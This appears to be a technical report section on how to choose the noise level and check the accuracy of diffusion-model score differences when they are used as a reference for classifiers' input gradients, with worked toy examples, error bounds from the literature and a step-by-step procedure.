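To get the direction of the Bayes-optimal gradient for clean images, take the difference between the class centres, (2, 0.2), and divide each entry by that pixel's variance within a class, which is 1 for the first pixel and 0.01 for the second. This gives (2, 20), or the direction (1, 10). The gradient is ten times as large for the second pixel, even though the centres differ by only 0.2 there, because that pixel hardly varies within a class.

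Noise adds σ² to both variances, so the exact score difference points along

(2/(1 + σ²), 0.2/(0.01 + σ²))

The table compares this direction with the gradients of two classifiers. One is the Bayes-optimal classifier for clean images, and the other uses only the first pixel, so its gradient points along (1, 0). The last column gives the best accuracy any classifier could reach on images with that much noise.

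| σ | Cosine with the optimal clean gradient | Cosine with the first-pixel gradient | Best accuracy on noised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.19 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 76% |

Noise of σ = 0.1 doubles the variance of the second pixel but barely changes the direction of the reference. Noise of σ = 0.5 multiplies that variance by 26, so the second pixel provides little evidence, while the first keeps most of its evidence. As σ grows further, the reference approaches the direction of the line joining the two centres, and its cosine similarity with the optimal clean gradient falls towards 0.20.

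Above σ ≈ 0.34, the first-pixel classifier agrees better with the reference than the optimal classifier does. It is less accurate on clean images (84% against 92%) but more robust. Starting from the centre of A, the smallest change that flips its prediction has length 1, while a change of length 0.20 is enough to flip the optimal classifier's.

This matters for any claim that robust classifiers have gradients closer to the score. In the example, a robust classifier's gradients match a noisy reference well because both neglect the same low-variance detail. How strongly this applies to photographs depends on how much of the class evidence lies in such detail. It applies only by analogy to the work of Srinivas and colleagues, who used single scores, not score differences. A sweep over σ would help test whether smoothing explains a robust classifier's advantage, because such an advantage should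 shrink or reverse as σ falls.

The example also shows that noise can change the gradient of log p(y | x) even where it leaves the value unchanged. Midway between the two centres, the probability of A is 50% at every noise level, but the gradient turns by 59 degrees between σ = 0 and σ = 0.5. Ganz and colleagues assume that moderate noise hardly changes log p(y | x), but this isn't enough to justify the comparison, which uses gradients.

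### Where the class information lies

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. At some point in this process, the image's class becomes fixed. Biroli and colleagues call this speciation in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024). They find that the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix determines when it happens. This eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most.

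The one-pixel world shows why such a rule makes sense. The noised density has two humps, one for night and one for day, when σ is below 1, and a single hump when σ is 1 or more. The values −1 and +1 have a variance of 1, so the humps merge when σ equals the square root of the variance. Likewise, the humps of any two tight clusters of equal size merge when σ reaches half the distance between their centres.

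Choosing σ from the covariance matrix requires only the training images, but the rule works here only because the direction of greatest variance also separates the classes. It fails for the two Gaussian classes, where the largest eigenvalue is about 2.0, which suggests σ ≈ 1.4, but the two humps merge at σ ≈ 0.32. The rule is likely to have a similar problem with photographs, because much of their variance is in overall brightness, which has little to do with what they show.

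*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* uses measures that involve the labels. One is a forward–backward experiment, which adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and checks whether the result still belongs to the original class. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the class probabilities given the noisy image, an ideal model restores the original class with probability Σqᵢ². With ten equally common classes, the average of this probability over noisy images falls from 1 without noise (if every clean image has a definite class) to 0.1 when the noise has erased the image completely.

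The paper reports this test on 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, using an unconditional model for 256-by-256-pixel images. It measures changes in class indirectly, by the cosine similarity between a classifier's logits for the original and for the reconstruction. The most common similarity stayed high at low noise, then fell sharply towards zero as the noise increased. It fell first for 64-by-64-pixel crops, then for 128-by-128 crops, and last for whole images. So a noise level that removes the class of a small crop can leave the class of the whole image intact.

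Image size therefore affects the choice of σ. In the paper's example, two Gaussian classes on a 20-by-20 grid have means of +1 and −1 in every pixel and unit variance. The information about the class that a small patch adds to its surroundings peaks at t ≈ 0.88. Image and noise are mixed in the proportions 1 − t and t, so this corresponds to σ = t/(1 − t) ≈ 7.3, far more than the difference of 2 between the class means in each pixel. The critical σ grows in proportion to the grid's side length.

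The same σ does less damage to a larger image. Doubling an image's width and height turns each pixel into four, and averaging those four halves the noise. By this rule, σ = 1.2 on 64-by-64 images does about as much damage as σ = 0.6 on 32-by-32 images, so the two levels that Srinivas and colleagues picked by eye are closer in effect than they look.

For choosing σ, the paper's most useful quantity is the conditioning gap, which measures how much a label changes the score. Its square is the average squared length of the score difference over labelled noisy images:

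Δ(σ)² = average of ‖∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)‖²

By Bayes' rule, the gap also measures how sensitive the ideal classifier of noised images is to changes in the image. The paper predicts that this sensitivity is low at both very low and very high noise levels, because the class is certain when there is little noise and the class probabilities return to the class frequencies when there is a lot. It derives the gap for Gaussian mixtures but does not measure it on photographs.

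In the one-pixel world, the score difference for day at a pixel value of 1 is 0.003 at σ = 0.5, rises to a maximum of 0.28 at σ ≈ 1.25, and falls to 0.19 at σ = 2. The position of the maximum depends on the units, so using it to pick σ instead of picking by eye still requires a choice of units. For a model that estimates the noise, the difference between the two outputs is σ times as large, and the maximum moves to σ ≈ 1.65. For denoised images, the difference is σ² times the score difference and keeps growing with σ, so it has no maximum.

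De Bruijn's identity offers a way around this. It gives the rate at which added Gaussian noise raises the entropy of a distribution. The paper applies the identity to a different gap. For the conditioning gap, it implies that σ²Δ(σ)² is the rate at which the noisy image loses information about its label as log σ increases. The area under this curve, plotted against log σ, is all the information that a clean image holds about its label. For CIFAR-10, that is log 10 ≈ 2.30 if every image determines its class, so a measured area far from 2.30 suggests errors in the estimated scores.

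A researcher can then specify σ as the noise level at which a given share of the label information is lost. This specification doesn't depend on how the model scales its output. In the one-pixel world, half the label information is lost at σ ≈ 0.98, almost exactly where the two humps merge. Losing half is too much for judging gradients on clean images, given how far the reference turned in the two-Gaussian example. A limit of 5% or 10% would also be arbitrary, but a researcher can fix it in advance and apply it to any dataset.

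### What guidance research adds

Classifier-free guidance amplifies the score difference, so the noise range in which guidance helps is indirect evidence of where that difference is useful. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2024) applied guidance only within an interval of noise levels. The images improved both visually and on quantitative metrics, and generation took less compute. The paper did not establish whether this interval overlaps with the one in which speciation happens.

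*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) learned the strength of guidance at each noise level rather than setting it by hand. The learned schedules are weak at high noise, stronger in parts of the middle range, and active in parts of the low range. When the paper applied guidance in only one range at a time, guidance at high noise mostly changed the scene's layout. In the middle range, it moved the content towards the requested class while keeping more of the original structure. At low noise, it changed local details. These results fit the middle values that Ganz and colleagues preferred.

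It is still only a rough guide. These papers judge guidance by the quality of generated images, and a direction can improve an image without being an accurate class gradient. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) attributes the benefit of starting guidance late to poor score estimates at high noise, so the weak guidance at those levels doesn't necessarily mean that the exact score difference has no class information. The large models in the learned-schedule experiments add noise to a compressed representation of the image, so their noise levels don't translate into noise levels for pixels.

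*Classifier-Free Guidance* also tracked the distance between the conditional and unconditional scores during generation. In the EDM2 family of models, the distance became so small that the researchers could stop guidance early without affecting the result. In the other models, it stayed substantial almost to the end. The two scores therefore nearly coincide at low noise only in some diffusion models, and one has to measure the distance for the model that supplies the reference.

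### Clean images and noised copies

On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 27.7, and nearly all noise vectors are between 26.6 and 28.8 long. At this noise level, a denoiser is therefore trained only on images about 27.7 away from a clean one. A clean image is at distance zero and resembles nothing in that training data.

The exact score is still defined at a clean image, but the network's output there is an extrapolation. A network set to σ = 0.5 probably smooths away some of the fine texture in a clean photograph as if it were noise. The estimated score is then the smoothed photograph minus the original, which looks much like an edge map. It would look meaningful even if it were far from the true score, which is another reason not to choose σ by appearance.

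At a noised copy the network works on familiar input, but a single score is then mostly noise. Write the copy as x = c + n, where c is the clean image and n is the noise. The score is

(D(x, σ) − x)/σ² = (D(x, σ) − c)/σ² − n/σ²

where the first term is the denoiser's error and the second is the noise, reversed. Suppose the denoiser misses the clean image by a distance of 5. With noise of length 27.7, the score then has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the reversed noise.

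At low noise, the score points straight towards the data manifold, as *TCFG* describes. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) proves that the score takes this direction as the noise vanishes, at any point close enough to the manifold. A noised copy's distance from the manifold is proportional to σ, and the score divides this distance by σ². The pull towards the manifold is therefore proportional to 1/σ and grows without limit as σ approaches zero, while the slope of the density along the manifold stays finite.

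Trained networks behave the same way, at least on simple data. Stanczuk and colleagues made many noised copies of a data point, computed the score at each, and counted the directions in which the scores had almost no component. This count should equal the dimension of the manifold. They got 11 and 51 for spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, and the correct value of 1 for a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions.

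According to *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the score at small noise is a projection onto the manifold with a correction for curvature, while at large noise it is a weighted sum of local components that pull towards different parts of the manifold. The small-noise result may not hold at σ = 0.5, because if pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.5, two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are about 39 apart, not much more than the length of the noise.

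The score difference avoids most of this trouble because the noisy image cancels in the subtraction. For single scores, averaging over many noised copies removes the noise slowly, since the random part shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies. Subtracting the known noise, by using D(x, σ) − c in place of D(x, σ) − x, works better and leaves the expected value unchanged.

The formula also helps to infer whether Srinivas and colleagues added noise before computing the score, which their paper doesn't say. The object is recognisable in the scores they show, which would be hard to achieve with single noised copies at σ = 0.5, so they probably evaluated the denoiser on clean images. Their code is public, and anyone reproducing the comparison should check it first. Ganz and colleagues don't say whether they added noise either, and it can't be inferred from their pictures because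 the noise cancels in a score difference.

Evaluating both vectors at the clean image takes the least compute and suits the classifier, but it requires the denoiser to extrapolate. The denoiser is better suited to evaluating both at the same noised copies, but an ordinary classifier wasn't trained on such images. Ho and Salimans note in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) that, for the same reason, classifier guidance can't use a standard pretrained classifier. A low cosine similarity at noised copies may therefore mean only that the classifier fails on noisy images.

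The third way is to compute the classifier's gradient at the clean image and average the score difference over noised copies of that image, so that each network receives the kind of input it was trained on. Because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average, the averaged score difference is the gradient, at the clean image, of the average log probability that an ideal classifier of noised images would assign to the class over those copies. This seems the best of the three ways for ordinary classifiers. However, copies on which the class is in doubt have longer score differences for the true class and so dominate the average. Comparing two classes directly, as in the previous section, avoids this.

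### Adding noise to a classifier's input

Averaging can also be applied to the classifier, and it is tempting to think that a classifier averaged over noise of level σ matches a score of level σ. Two different averages are easy to confuse here. A smoothed classifier averages its outputs over noisy copies of an image x. The noised class probability p(y | x), whose gradient the score difference gives, takes x to be already noisy. It averages over the clean images that could lie behind x, weighted by how likely each one is:

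p(y | x) = average of p(y | c) over clean images c, given x

In the one-pixel world, suppose a classifier labels every positive value "day", the pixel is 0.5, and σ = 0.5. Adding noise leaves the value positive 84% of the time, so the smoothed classifier gives day a probability of 0.84. Only two clean images could have produced the pixel, and day is much more likely, so the noised class probability is 0.982.

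With more than one pixel, the directions differ as well. For the two Gaussian classes, the optimal classifier of clean images depends only on the sum 2x₁ + 20x₂. Averaging this classifier over added noise gives another function of the same sum, so the gradient of the smoothed classifier points along (1, 10) at every σ. The gradient of the noised class probability turns away from that direction as σ grows. At σ = 0.5, the cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.52, whether one evaluates both at the clean image, evaluates both at noised copies, or averages. No choice of evaluation point removes the mismatch, because these are gradients of different functions.

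Averaging an ordinary classifier's outputs over clean images sampled with the diffusion model can't show whether the classifier's input gradients are good. The average is the classifier's noised class probability, and its gradient is the covariance between the classifier's output and the sampled clean images, divided by σ². In the one-pixel world this gives 0.14, as before. The formula contains no derivative of the classifier, so a classifier with correct outputs on real images would pass the test however bad its input gradients were.

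If a classifier is trained on images with added noise of level σ and their original labels, the score difference at the same σ is exactly the right reference for its gradients at noised copies. This is because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the classifier's output equals the noised class probability at that σ. Srinivas and colleagues used this objective for randomized smoothing, one of their methods for training robust classifiers.

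A noise-trained classifier should therefore have its highest similarity near its own training noise level, once both levels are on the same pixel scale. Against a reference at σ = 0.5, a classifier trained at σ = 0.5 has an advantage over one trained at σ = 0.1, even if both are equally close to optimal at their own levels. A sweep over reference noise levels would give two curves with different peaks. Classifiers trained at several known levels can also be used to test the whole set-up, because each curve should peak near its classifier's training level.

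### A procedure

The following steps leave little to be decided by eye.

1. **Convert timesteps to σ.** For a model that shrinks the clean image by a factor λ and adds noise of standard deviation s, the noise level on the scale of the clean image is σ = s/λ. In the common case where λ² + s² = 1, a timestep with λ² = 0.8 corresponds to σ = √(0.2/0.8) = 0.5. The network then expects λ(c + n) as its input, not c + n.

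2. **Match the pixel scales.** Diffusion models often use pixel values from −1 to 1 and classifiers values from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 for one is 0.25 for the other. Many classifiers also divide each colour channel by its own standard deviation. This step belongs inside the function that one differentiates, because otherwise the channels carry different weights in the two vectors. Resolution counts too. If one shrinks photographs from 224 to 64 pixels a side for the diffusion model, σ = 1.2 on the small image corresponds to about 4.2 on the large one.

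3. **Choose the point of evaluation and state it.** For ordinary classifiers, take the gradient at the clean image and average the score difference over noised copies. For classifiers trained with noise, evaluate both at the same noised copies. Use the same images, target classes and noise for every classifier.

4. **Sweep σ.** About ten levels with equal ratios between them, say from 0.05 to 5 for 32-by-32 images on the scale from −1 to 1, should cover both ends of the trade-off. At each level, record σ²Δ(σ)² as well as the similarities, so that readers can see where the label information disappears.

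5. **Fix the rule for any single value beforehand.** Exact scores favour a low σ for judging gradients on clean images, and estimation error is the main reason not to go lower. A sensible rule is therefore to take the lowest σ at which the score difference passes a check of its accuracy, as long as no more than a stated share of the label information is gone. Apply the rule to a separate set of images before computing any classifier's similarity.

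6. **Report the whole curve.** If one classifier is ahead at every level that passes the accuracy check, the ranking doesn't depend on σ. If the curves cross, as they do at σ ≈ 0.34 for the two Gaussian classes, report the level at which they cross alongside the ranking.

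## Checking whether the score estimate is accurate enough

The best reference for a classifier of clean images would come from exact scores at a very low noise level σ. A trained diffusion model only estimates the scores, usually least accurately at low noise, so estimation error limits how low σ can be. This error cannot be measured directly on photographs, because their true score is unknown. Indirect checks include whether separately trained models agree, how closely a model's estimate matches the true score on artificial data where that score is known, and how well the model removes noise.

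### Networks trained on different faces

A distribution has only one score at each noise level, so if two networks trained on different samples from it give different scores, at least one of them is wrong. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, applied this test to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, which they shrank to 80 by 80 pixels and converted to greyscale. They trained pairs of denoisers on sets of 1 to 100,000 images, with no images shared within a pair, and then gave both denoisers in each pair the same noisy images.

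Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed in 2023 that two such denoisers turn the same pure noise into nearly the same face if each was trained on enough images. Pavlova and Wei reproduced this, but found that the denoisers agreed less on images with little noise. With 100,000 training images each, the two networks' denoising directions agreed almost perfectly at σ = 1.0, but their cosine similarity was only 0.55 at σ = 0.001, the lowest noise level in the study. The denoised images looked alike at every level, so inspecting them doesn't reveal this disagreement.

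A cosine of 0.55 implies a large error in the score. If the two networks' errors are independent, equally long and perpendicular to the true score, the cosine between their estimates is 1/(1 + r²), where r is the length of the error relative to the true score. A cosine of 0.55 then gives r ≈ 0.9. At σ = 0.001, the noise on an 80-by-80 image has a length of 0.08, so an error of about 0.0009 per pixel is enough to produce this r. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a quarter of the step between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image. The score formula magnifies this small error by dividing by σ².

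More training images helped only up to a point. With 1,000 images or fewer, the cosine fell towards 0 at σ = 0.01 and below, although agreement was still fairly good at σ = 0.2 and above. With 10,000 images or more, the lowest cosine levelled off at about 0.55 to 0.60. The remaining disagreement therefore probably comes more from the network or its training than from a shortage of images.

Pavlova and Wei also tested whether denoising brings a noisy image closer to the clean one. With the network trained on 100,000 images, denoising helped a lot at high noise and hardly at all at σ = 0.05, and at lower noise levels it moved the image further away. The results were about the same for training images and new images, so memorization can't explain them.

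This result is weaker evidence about the score than the cosines are, because it comes from applying the denoiser repeatedly. A perfect denoiser applied once cannot increase the expected squared distance to the clean image, since it could always do as well by returning the noisy image unchanged. Many small steps instead tend to end at one of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. An image drawn at random from these candidates has twice the expected squared distance to the true clean image that the one-step estimate has. If the noise hides much real detail, repeated denoising can therefore move the image further from the clean one even with an exact score.

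The training objective also matters. The networks above minimised the squared error of the denoised image. Pavlova and Wei repeated the comparison with a noise-conditional score network, which minimises the squared error of the score itself, and found that the disagreement at low noise was milder but still present. It was probably milder because the error in the score equals the error in the denoised image divided by σ². Score errors at σ = 0.001 therefore add almost nothing to the image loss but count heavily in the score loss.

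These numbers come from small greyscale faces and networks trained on a single graphics card. Applying them to a larger model or to CIFAR-10 requires repeating the test first. The σ = 0.05 threshold in particular depends on image size, pixel scale and the network.

There is some evidence that a score network trained on CIFAR-10 does not fully memorise its training images. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) added noise to 10,000 training images and compared the learned score with the direction back to the clean image. At noise as low as σ = 0.01, the score of a network that had memorised its training set would point straight back, giving a cosine similarity of 1. The average was 0.74 on CIFAR-10, against 0.99 on Cat-Caracal, an image set that the network had nearly memorised.

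The CIFAR-10 network had therefore not memorised its images to this extent, but we can't judge how accurate its score is from a cosine of 0.74 alone. Even an exact score doesn't point straight back to the original image, because some of the noise is indistinguishable from real detail. If the best possible denoiser leaves a fraction f of the squared noise, an exact score has a cosine of about √(1 − f), which would be 0.74 if f were 0.45.

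### Why the error grows as the noise shrinks

To estimate the slope of a density at scale σ, one needs training images within a distance of about σ. In d dimensions, the expected number of such images is proportional to nσᵈ, where n is the size of the training set, so at low noise there are soon none. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models*, turned this into a bound. They constructed an estimator whose average squared score error at low noise is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

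1 / (n σ^(d+2))

In one dimension, halving σ multiplies this bound by eight. They argue that no estimator can improve on the bound's dependence on n and σ when nothing more is known about the distribution. This matters because a growing upper bound doesn't by itself prove that the error grows. They also trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and its error grew at about the rate the formula gives for d = 1. This is weak support, since MNIST images have 784 pixels and their exact score is unknown.

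With d = 3,072, the bound is useless, because halving σ would multiply it by 2 to the power of 3,074. Real images are easier if they lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis (2024), in *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions*, prove that the number of pixels then affects the rate only through logarithmic factors. Below a certain noise level, their bound implies an average squared score error of at most about

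1 / (σ² n^(2α/(2α+d)))

where d is now the dimension of the manifold and α measures how smooth the density is along it. The threshold is σ ≈ n^(−1/(2α+d)), roughly the spacing between neighbouring training images on the manifold.

On a manifold, the squared length of the exact score also grows as 1/σ². In this bound, the relative error therefore stops growing as the noise approaches zero, but the absolute error keeps growing. More data reduces both slowly. For a manifold of dimension 30 with α = 1, the bound scales as n^(-1/16), so a hundred times as many images would lower it by only a quarter.

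Both results concern specially constructed estimators and leave out the errors of ordinary training. Hurault, Terris and colleagues (2025), in *From Score Matching to Diffusion*, calculated these errors for Gaussian data, whose exact score is a linear function of the image, so their model is just a matrix and a constant vector. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each random example. Because they used a fixed learning rate τ (the size of each adjustment), the model keeps fluctuating around the best solution.

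To leading order, the variance of the learned matrix has a part proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of training images, and a part proportional to τ/σ². As σ approaches zero, the 1/N part levels off, but the τ/σ² part grows without limit, and more images don't reduce it. The spread of results across many independent models trained on ten-dimensional data closely matched the formula for small τ and large N.

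This could explain why the agreement between Pavlova and Wei's networks stopped improving beyond 10,000 images, since they used the same learning rate for every set. The explanation is uncertain because their networks are far from linear and they used a different optimiser. If it is right, lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, or averaging the weights over many steps, would improve a low-noise reference more than collecting more images would.

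### Subtracting two long vectors

Comparing the scores with a classifier requires subtracting one score from another, and the difference is much shorter than either score. At σ = 0.05, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.77. Dividing by σ² gives about 1,109, which is roughly the length of each score at the noisy image.

The exact score is somewhat shorter. *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score* (George and Macris, 2026) gives a formula for its average squared length. In the notation used here, the formula for a CIFAR-10 image is 3072/σ² − M/σ⁴, where M is the average squared error of the ideal denoiser. If M is a fifth of the average squared length of the noise, the score's length is about 990 instead of 1,109.

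Suppose the true score difference has a length of 5 and each estimated score has an independent error of 1% of its length. Both figures are illustrative, not measured. Each error then has a length of 11.1. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the error in the difference has a length of about √2 × 11.1 = 15.7. The estimated difference has a length of about √(5² + 15.7²) = 16.5, and its cosine similarity with the true difference is about 5/16.5 = 0.30.

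The table repeats the calculation for other noise levels. The last column shows the result if the two errors have a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.

| σ | Length of each score | Error of the difference | Cosine with the truth, independent errors | Cosine with the truth, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,109 | 15.7 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 554 | 7.8 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 277 | 3.9 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
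| 0.5 | 111 | 1.6 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The correlation matters because any error the two scores share cancels in the subtraction. If both scores are wrong by the same vector e, then (s₁ + e) − (s₂ + e) = s₁ − s₂. When one network processes the same noisy image with and without the label, it uses the same weights both times and probably blurs much of the same texture. If their errors have correlation ρ, the error of the difference is √(2(1 − ρ)) times the error of one score, so raising ρ from 0 to 0.99 reduces this error as much as making each score ten times as accurate.

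The assumed length of 5 is high for an image's true class. By the identity in the previous section, σ² times the average squared length of the true-class difference is the rate at which label information is lost as log σ increases. A length of 5 at every level from σ = 0.05 to σ = 0.5 would mean a loss of 3.1 nats, but a CIFAR-10 label contains only log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. Differences for wrong classes can be longer.

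An assumed error of 1% may also be too optimistic at low noise, since the error implied by the face networks is 90% at σ = 0.001. If the errors are independent, each score must be accurate to about 0.15% for the cosine to reach 0.9 at σ = 0.05.

The difference is also small in pixel terms. At σ = 0.05, a score difference of length 5 changes the denoised image by 5 × σ² = 0.0125, or about 0.0002 per pixel value, which is about 1/35 of a grey level on a scale from −1 to 1. Many models run in 16-bit arithmetic, which can't represent such a small change to a number near 1, so a network that outputs the clean image should run in 32-bit arithmetic at this noise level. At σ = 0.5, the same score difference changes each pixel value by about three grey levels.

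### Good images do not certify a good score

A model can generate convincing images without having an accurate score. In *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can end up exactly on the data manifold even with a very inaccurate score. In the usual continuous-time version of generation, an error less than half the length of the true score at every point is small enough. In a version with finite steps, the error only has to be smaller than the true score. They warn that the distribution of the generated images along the manifold may still be wrong.

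Close to the manifold and at low noise, the true score points almost straight at the manifold, so an error shorter than the score can't reverse it, and the estimate keeps a component towards the manifold. But at σ = 0.05, half the length of the score is about 554, more than a hundred times the assumed score difference of 5. A model within the limits of the theorem could therefore get the effect of the label completely wrong and still produce realistic images.

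The part of the score that points towards the manifold is also easy to learn. George and Macris show that, for data on a flat manifold, even a network that has memorised its training images gets this part right, because every training image lies on the manifold. This part dominates the score at low noise, so a network can have a small overall error and still be badly wrong along the manifold, where the images of different classes differ.

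This also makes image-quality metrics such as Fréchet inception distance less useful for choosing a diffusion model for the reference. They reflect some errors in the distribution along the manifold, such as missing kinds of images, but they don't measure the score difference at a particular image and noise level.

### Agreement on the score difference

The most direct check is to estimate the score difference with two independently trained models, using the same noisy images, labels and σ for both. The cosine similarity between the two estimates is then computed at each noise level.

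Models should be compared on their score differences rather than on the scores themselves. In the subtraction example at σ = 0.05, two models with 1% errors would produce scores with a cosine similarity of 0.9999, because both scores consist mostly of the same reversed noise. Their score differences would have a cosine similarity of only 0.09.

If the two models' errors are independent and equally large, the agreement between their score differences is the square of each one's cosine similarity with the truth. An agreement of 0.81 therefore means that each has a cosine of 0.9 with the true difference. (The same relation can be used to correct a classifier's measured similarity for error in the reference.)

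Agreement between two models can't reveal errors they share. Training them on disjoint sets exposes errors specific to the training images, and using different architectures exposes some of the errors that come from the network. But if each model sees only half the data, it is probably less accurate than one trained on all of it, and the agreement then understates the full model's accuracy.

### A test distribution with a known score

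With artificial data, the error can be measured directly. *Score Approximation for Diffusion Models on Arbitrary Low-Dimensional Structures* (2026) places 16,384 points in a 32-dimensional space and adds Gaussian noise. The noised distribution is an average of 16,384 bell curves, so its exact score follows from the weighted-average formula for the ideal denoiser. The paper evaluates this formula in 64-bit arithmetic and measures every error against it. The finest gaps between the points are about 0.00006 wide, far smaller than the lowest noise level of 0.0125, so the points behave like a continuous set at every noise level in the study.

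Pavlova and Wei used a similar test with two-dimensional data and 100,000 training points. All their networks learned the score of well-separated round clusters accurately. With long, thin clusters, the network trained on image error failed to follow the long axis, especially in the sparse tails, while the two trained by score matching did much better. With twelve elongated clusters arranged in a spiral, every network's estimate wrongly pointed straight towards the centre instead of along the curve. The agreement check would miss this error because two such networks would agree with each other.

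The results for round clusters may not hold in higher dimensions. In 100 dimensions, Pavlova and Wei measured the distance between two networks' results after denoising the same points. The networks disagreed most on round clusters and least on elongated ones. Pavlova and Wei suggest that both networks follow the same main directions when clusters are elongated, but can take many different paths when clusters are round.

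A classifier comparison requires artificial data with classes. One could fit a mixture of Gaussians to the real images of each class, draw as many artificial images as the real training set contains, and train the same network on them with the same settings. The class-conditional and unconditional scores of the artificial data can be computed exactly, so one can calculate the cosine similarity between the estimated and true score differences at every σ.

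If the network fails this test at some noise level, it is unlikely to do better on photographs, which have finer and more complicated structure. Passing shows only that the network and training procedure can handle the number of pixels and images, because Gaussian mixtures lack the sharp edges and curved structure of real images.

### Denoising error on held-out images

The denoising error is the squared distance between the denoised image and the clean one, averaged over images that the network did not see in training. George and Macris prove that it splits into two parts, which in this report's notation are

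denoising error = σ⁴ × average squared score error + M

where M is again the error of the ideal denoiser. The split works because the ideal denoiser's output is the average of the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. What remains averages to zero at every noisy image, so it is uncorrelated with anything the network can compute from that image.

Since M is unknown, a low denoising error doesn't by itself prove that the score is accurate. A 1% score error adds only about a ten-thousandth of the squared noise to the denoising error, and M can be thousands of times larger than that. But M is the same for every network, so at each σ the model with the lower denoising error has the more accurate score, and the difference between two models' denoising errors gives a lower bound on the worse model's score error.

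The check has to use images the network was not trained on. George and Macris analysed a simple network with fixed random features and found that, once it had about as many features as there were training images, its error on those images fell while its score error rose sharply.

The same argument gives a check on the score difference itself. For ideal denoisers, the true label lowers the average denoising error by exactly the average squared distance between the outputs with and without the label. In a trained model, the errors of the two outputs usually make that distance larger, without a matching improvement in denoising. The ratio

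(error without the label − error with the label) / average squared distance between the outputs

is therefore 1 for exact scores. If the two outputs are equally inaccurate and their errors are unrelated to the true difference, the ratio equals the squared cosine similarity between the estimated and the true score difference. In the subtraction example it would be 0.09 at σ = 0.05 and 0.91 at σ = 0.5.

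This check needs only one diffusion model and can detect errors that two models share. If two models agree at 0.8 but each has a ratio of 0.4, they probably share errors. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates the effect of the label, or its unconditional output is less accurate than its conditional one.

The improvement from the label is small at low noise, so measuring it takes many noisy images. In the example at σ = 0.05, about 70,000 noisy images (seven for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images) are enough to measure it to within 10%. The runs with and without the label have to use the same noisy images so that most of the random variation cancels.

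The ratio checks accuracy only for the true labels. A photograph of a deer can't be used to measure how accurately the model denoises with the label "horse", because there is no corresponding horse image to compare with the output. Wrong-class targets are otherwise the better choice, but they need another check.

### Classification with the conditional scores

A class-conditional denoiser can also serve as a classifier. One adds noise to several copies of a test image, denoises each copy once with every label, and picks the label whose outputs are closest on average to the clean image. If the labels affect the denoised image in the right way, this method should usually pick the true class.

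The accuracy is most informative when computed separately for each noise level. At low noise, an exact denoiser would classify almost perfectly, but a trained network may barely use the label, which makes the distances for all labels nearly the same. If the accuracy drops as σ falls, the scores for wrong classes are no longer reliable, even if the true-label checks still look good. Averaging over more copies raises the accuracy, so the number of copies should be the same at every noise level.

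High classification accuracy doesn't show that the score difference is accurate, because classification depends only on which label gives the smallest squared error. In the one-pixel world, a correct denoiser outputs +1 for the label "day" and −1 for "night". Suppose a bad one outputs +0.5 and −0.5 instead. For a clean image of day, its squared errors are 0.25 for "day" and 2.25 for "night", and these are reversed for a clean image of night, so it classifies every image correctly. But at a noisy pixel value of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, its score for "day" is (0.5 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0, while the true score is 2.

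A reasonable lower limit for σ is the smallest value at which the agreement between two models' score differences is at least 0.8 and the label ratio is not much lower. An agreement of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.9 with the truth if the models' errors are independent. If the comparison uses wrong-class targets, the classification accuracy should also still be close to its highest value. These thresholds are a matter of judgement. If no noise level passes, the diffusion model isn't accurate enough to judge the direction of a classifier's gradient at individual images.

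## Computing the similarity and judging its size

A cosine similarity of 0.30 between a classifier's input gradient and the score difference can be good or poor, depending on how similar two unrelated vectors of this kind usually are and how far the estimated score difference is from the true one. Both vary with image size, the noise level σ and the diffusion model, so there is no universal threshold for a high cosine.

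### From one image to a test set

Once the target class, σ and the point of evaluation are settled, the calculation for one image has four steps.

1. Write a single function that takes the image in the diffusion model's pixel scale and resolution, converts it to what the classifier expects, runs the classifier and returns the log odds of the target class. Differentiate this function with respect to its input.
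2. Run the diffusion model on noised copies of the image, with and without the label, and average the score difference over the copies.
3. Arrange both results as lists of numbers in the same order and compute their cosine similarity in 64-bit arithmetic.
4. Move the image a short distance δ in the direction of the gradient and confirm that the log odds rise by about δ times the gradient's length. This catches sign errors and mistakes in the differentiation.

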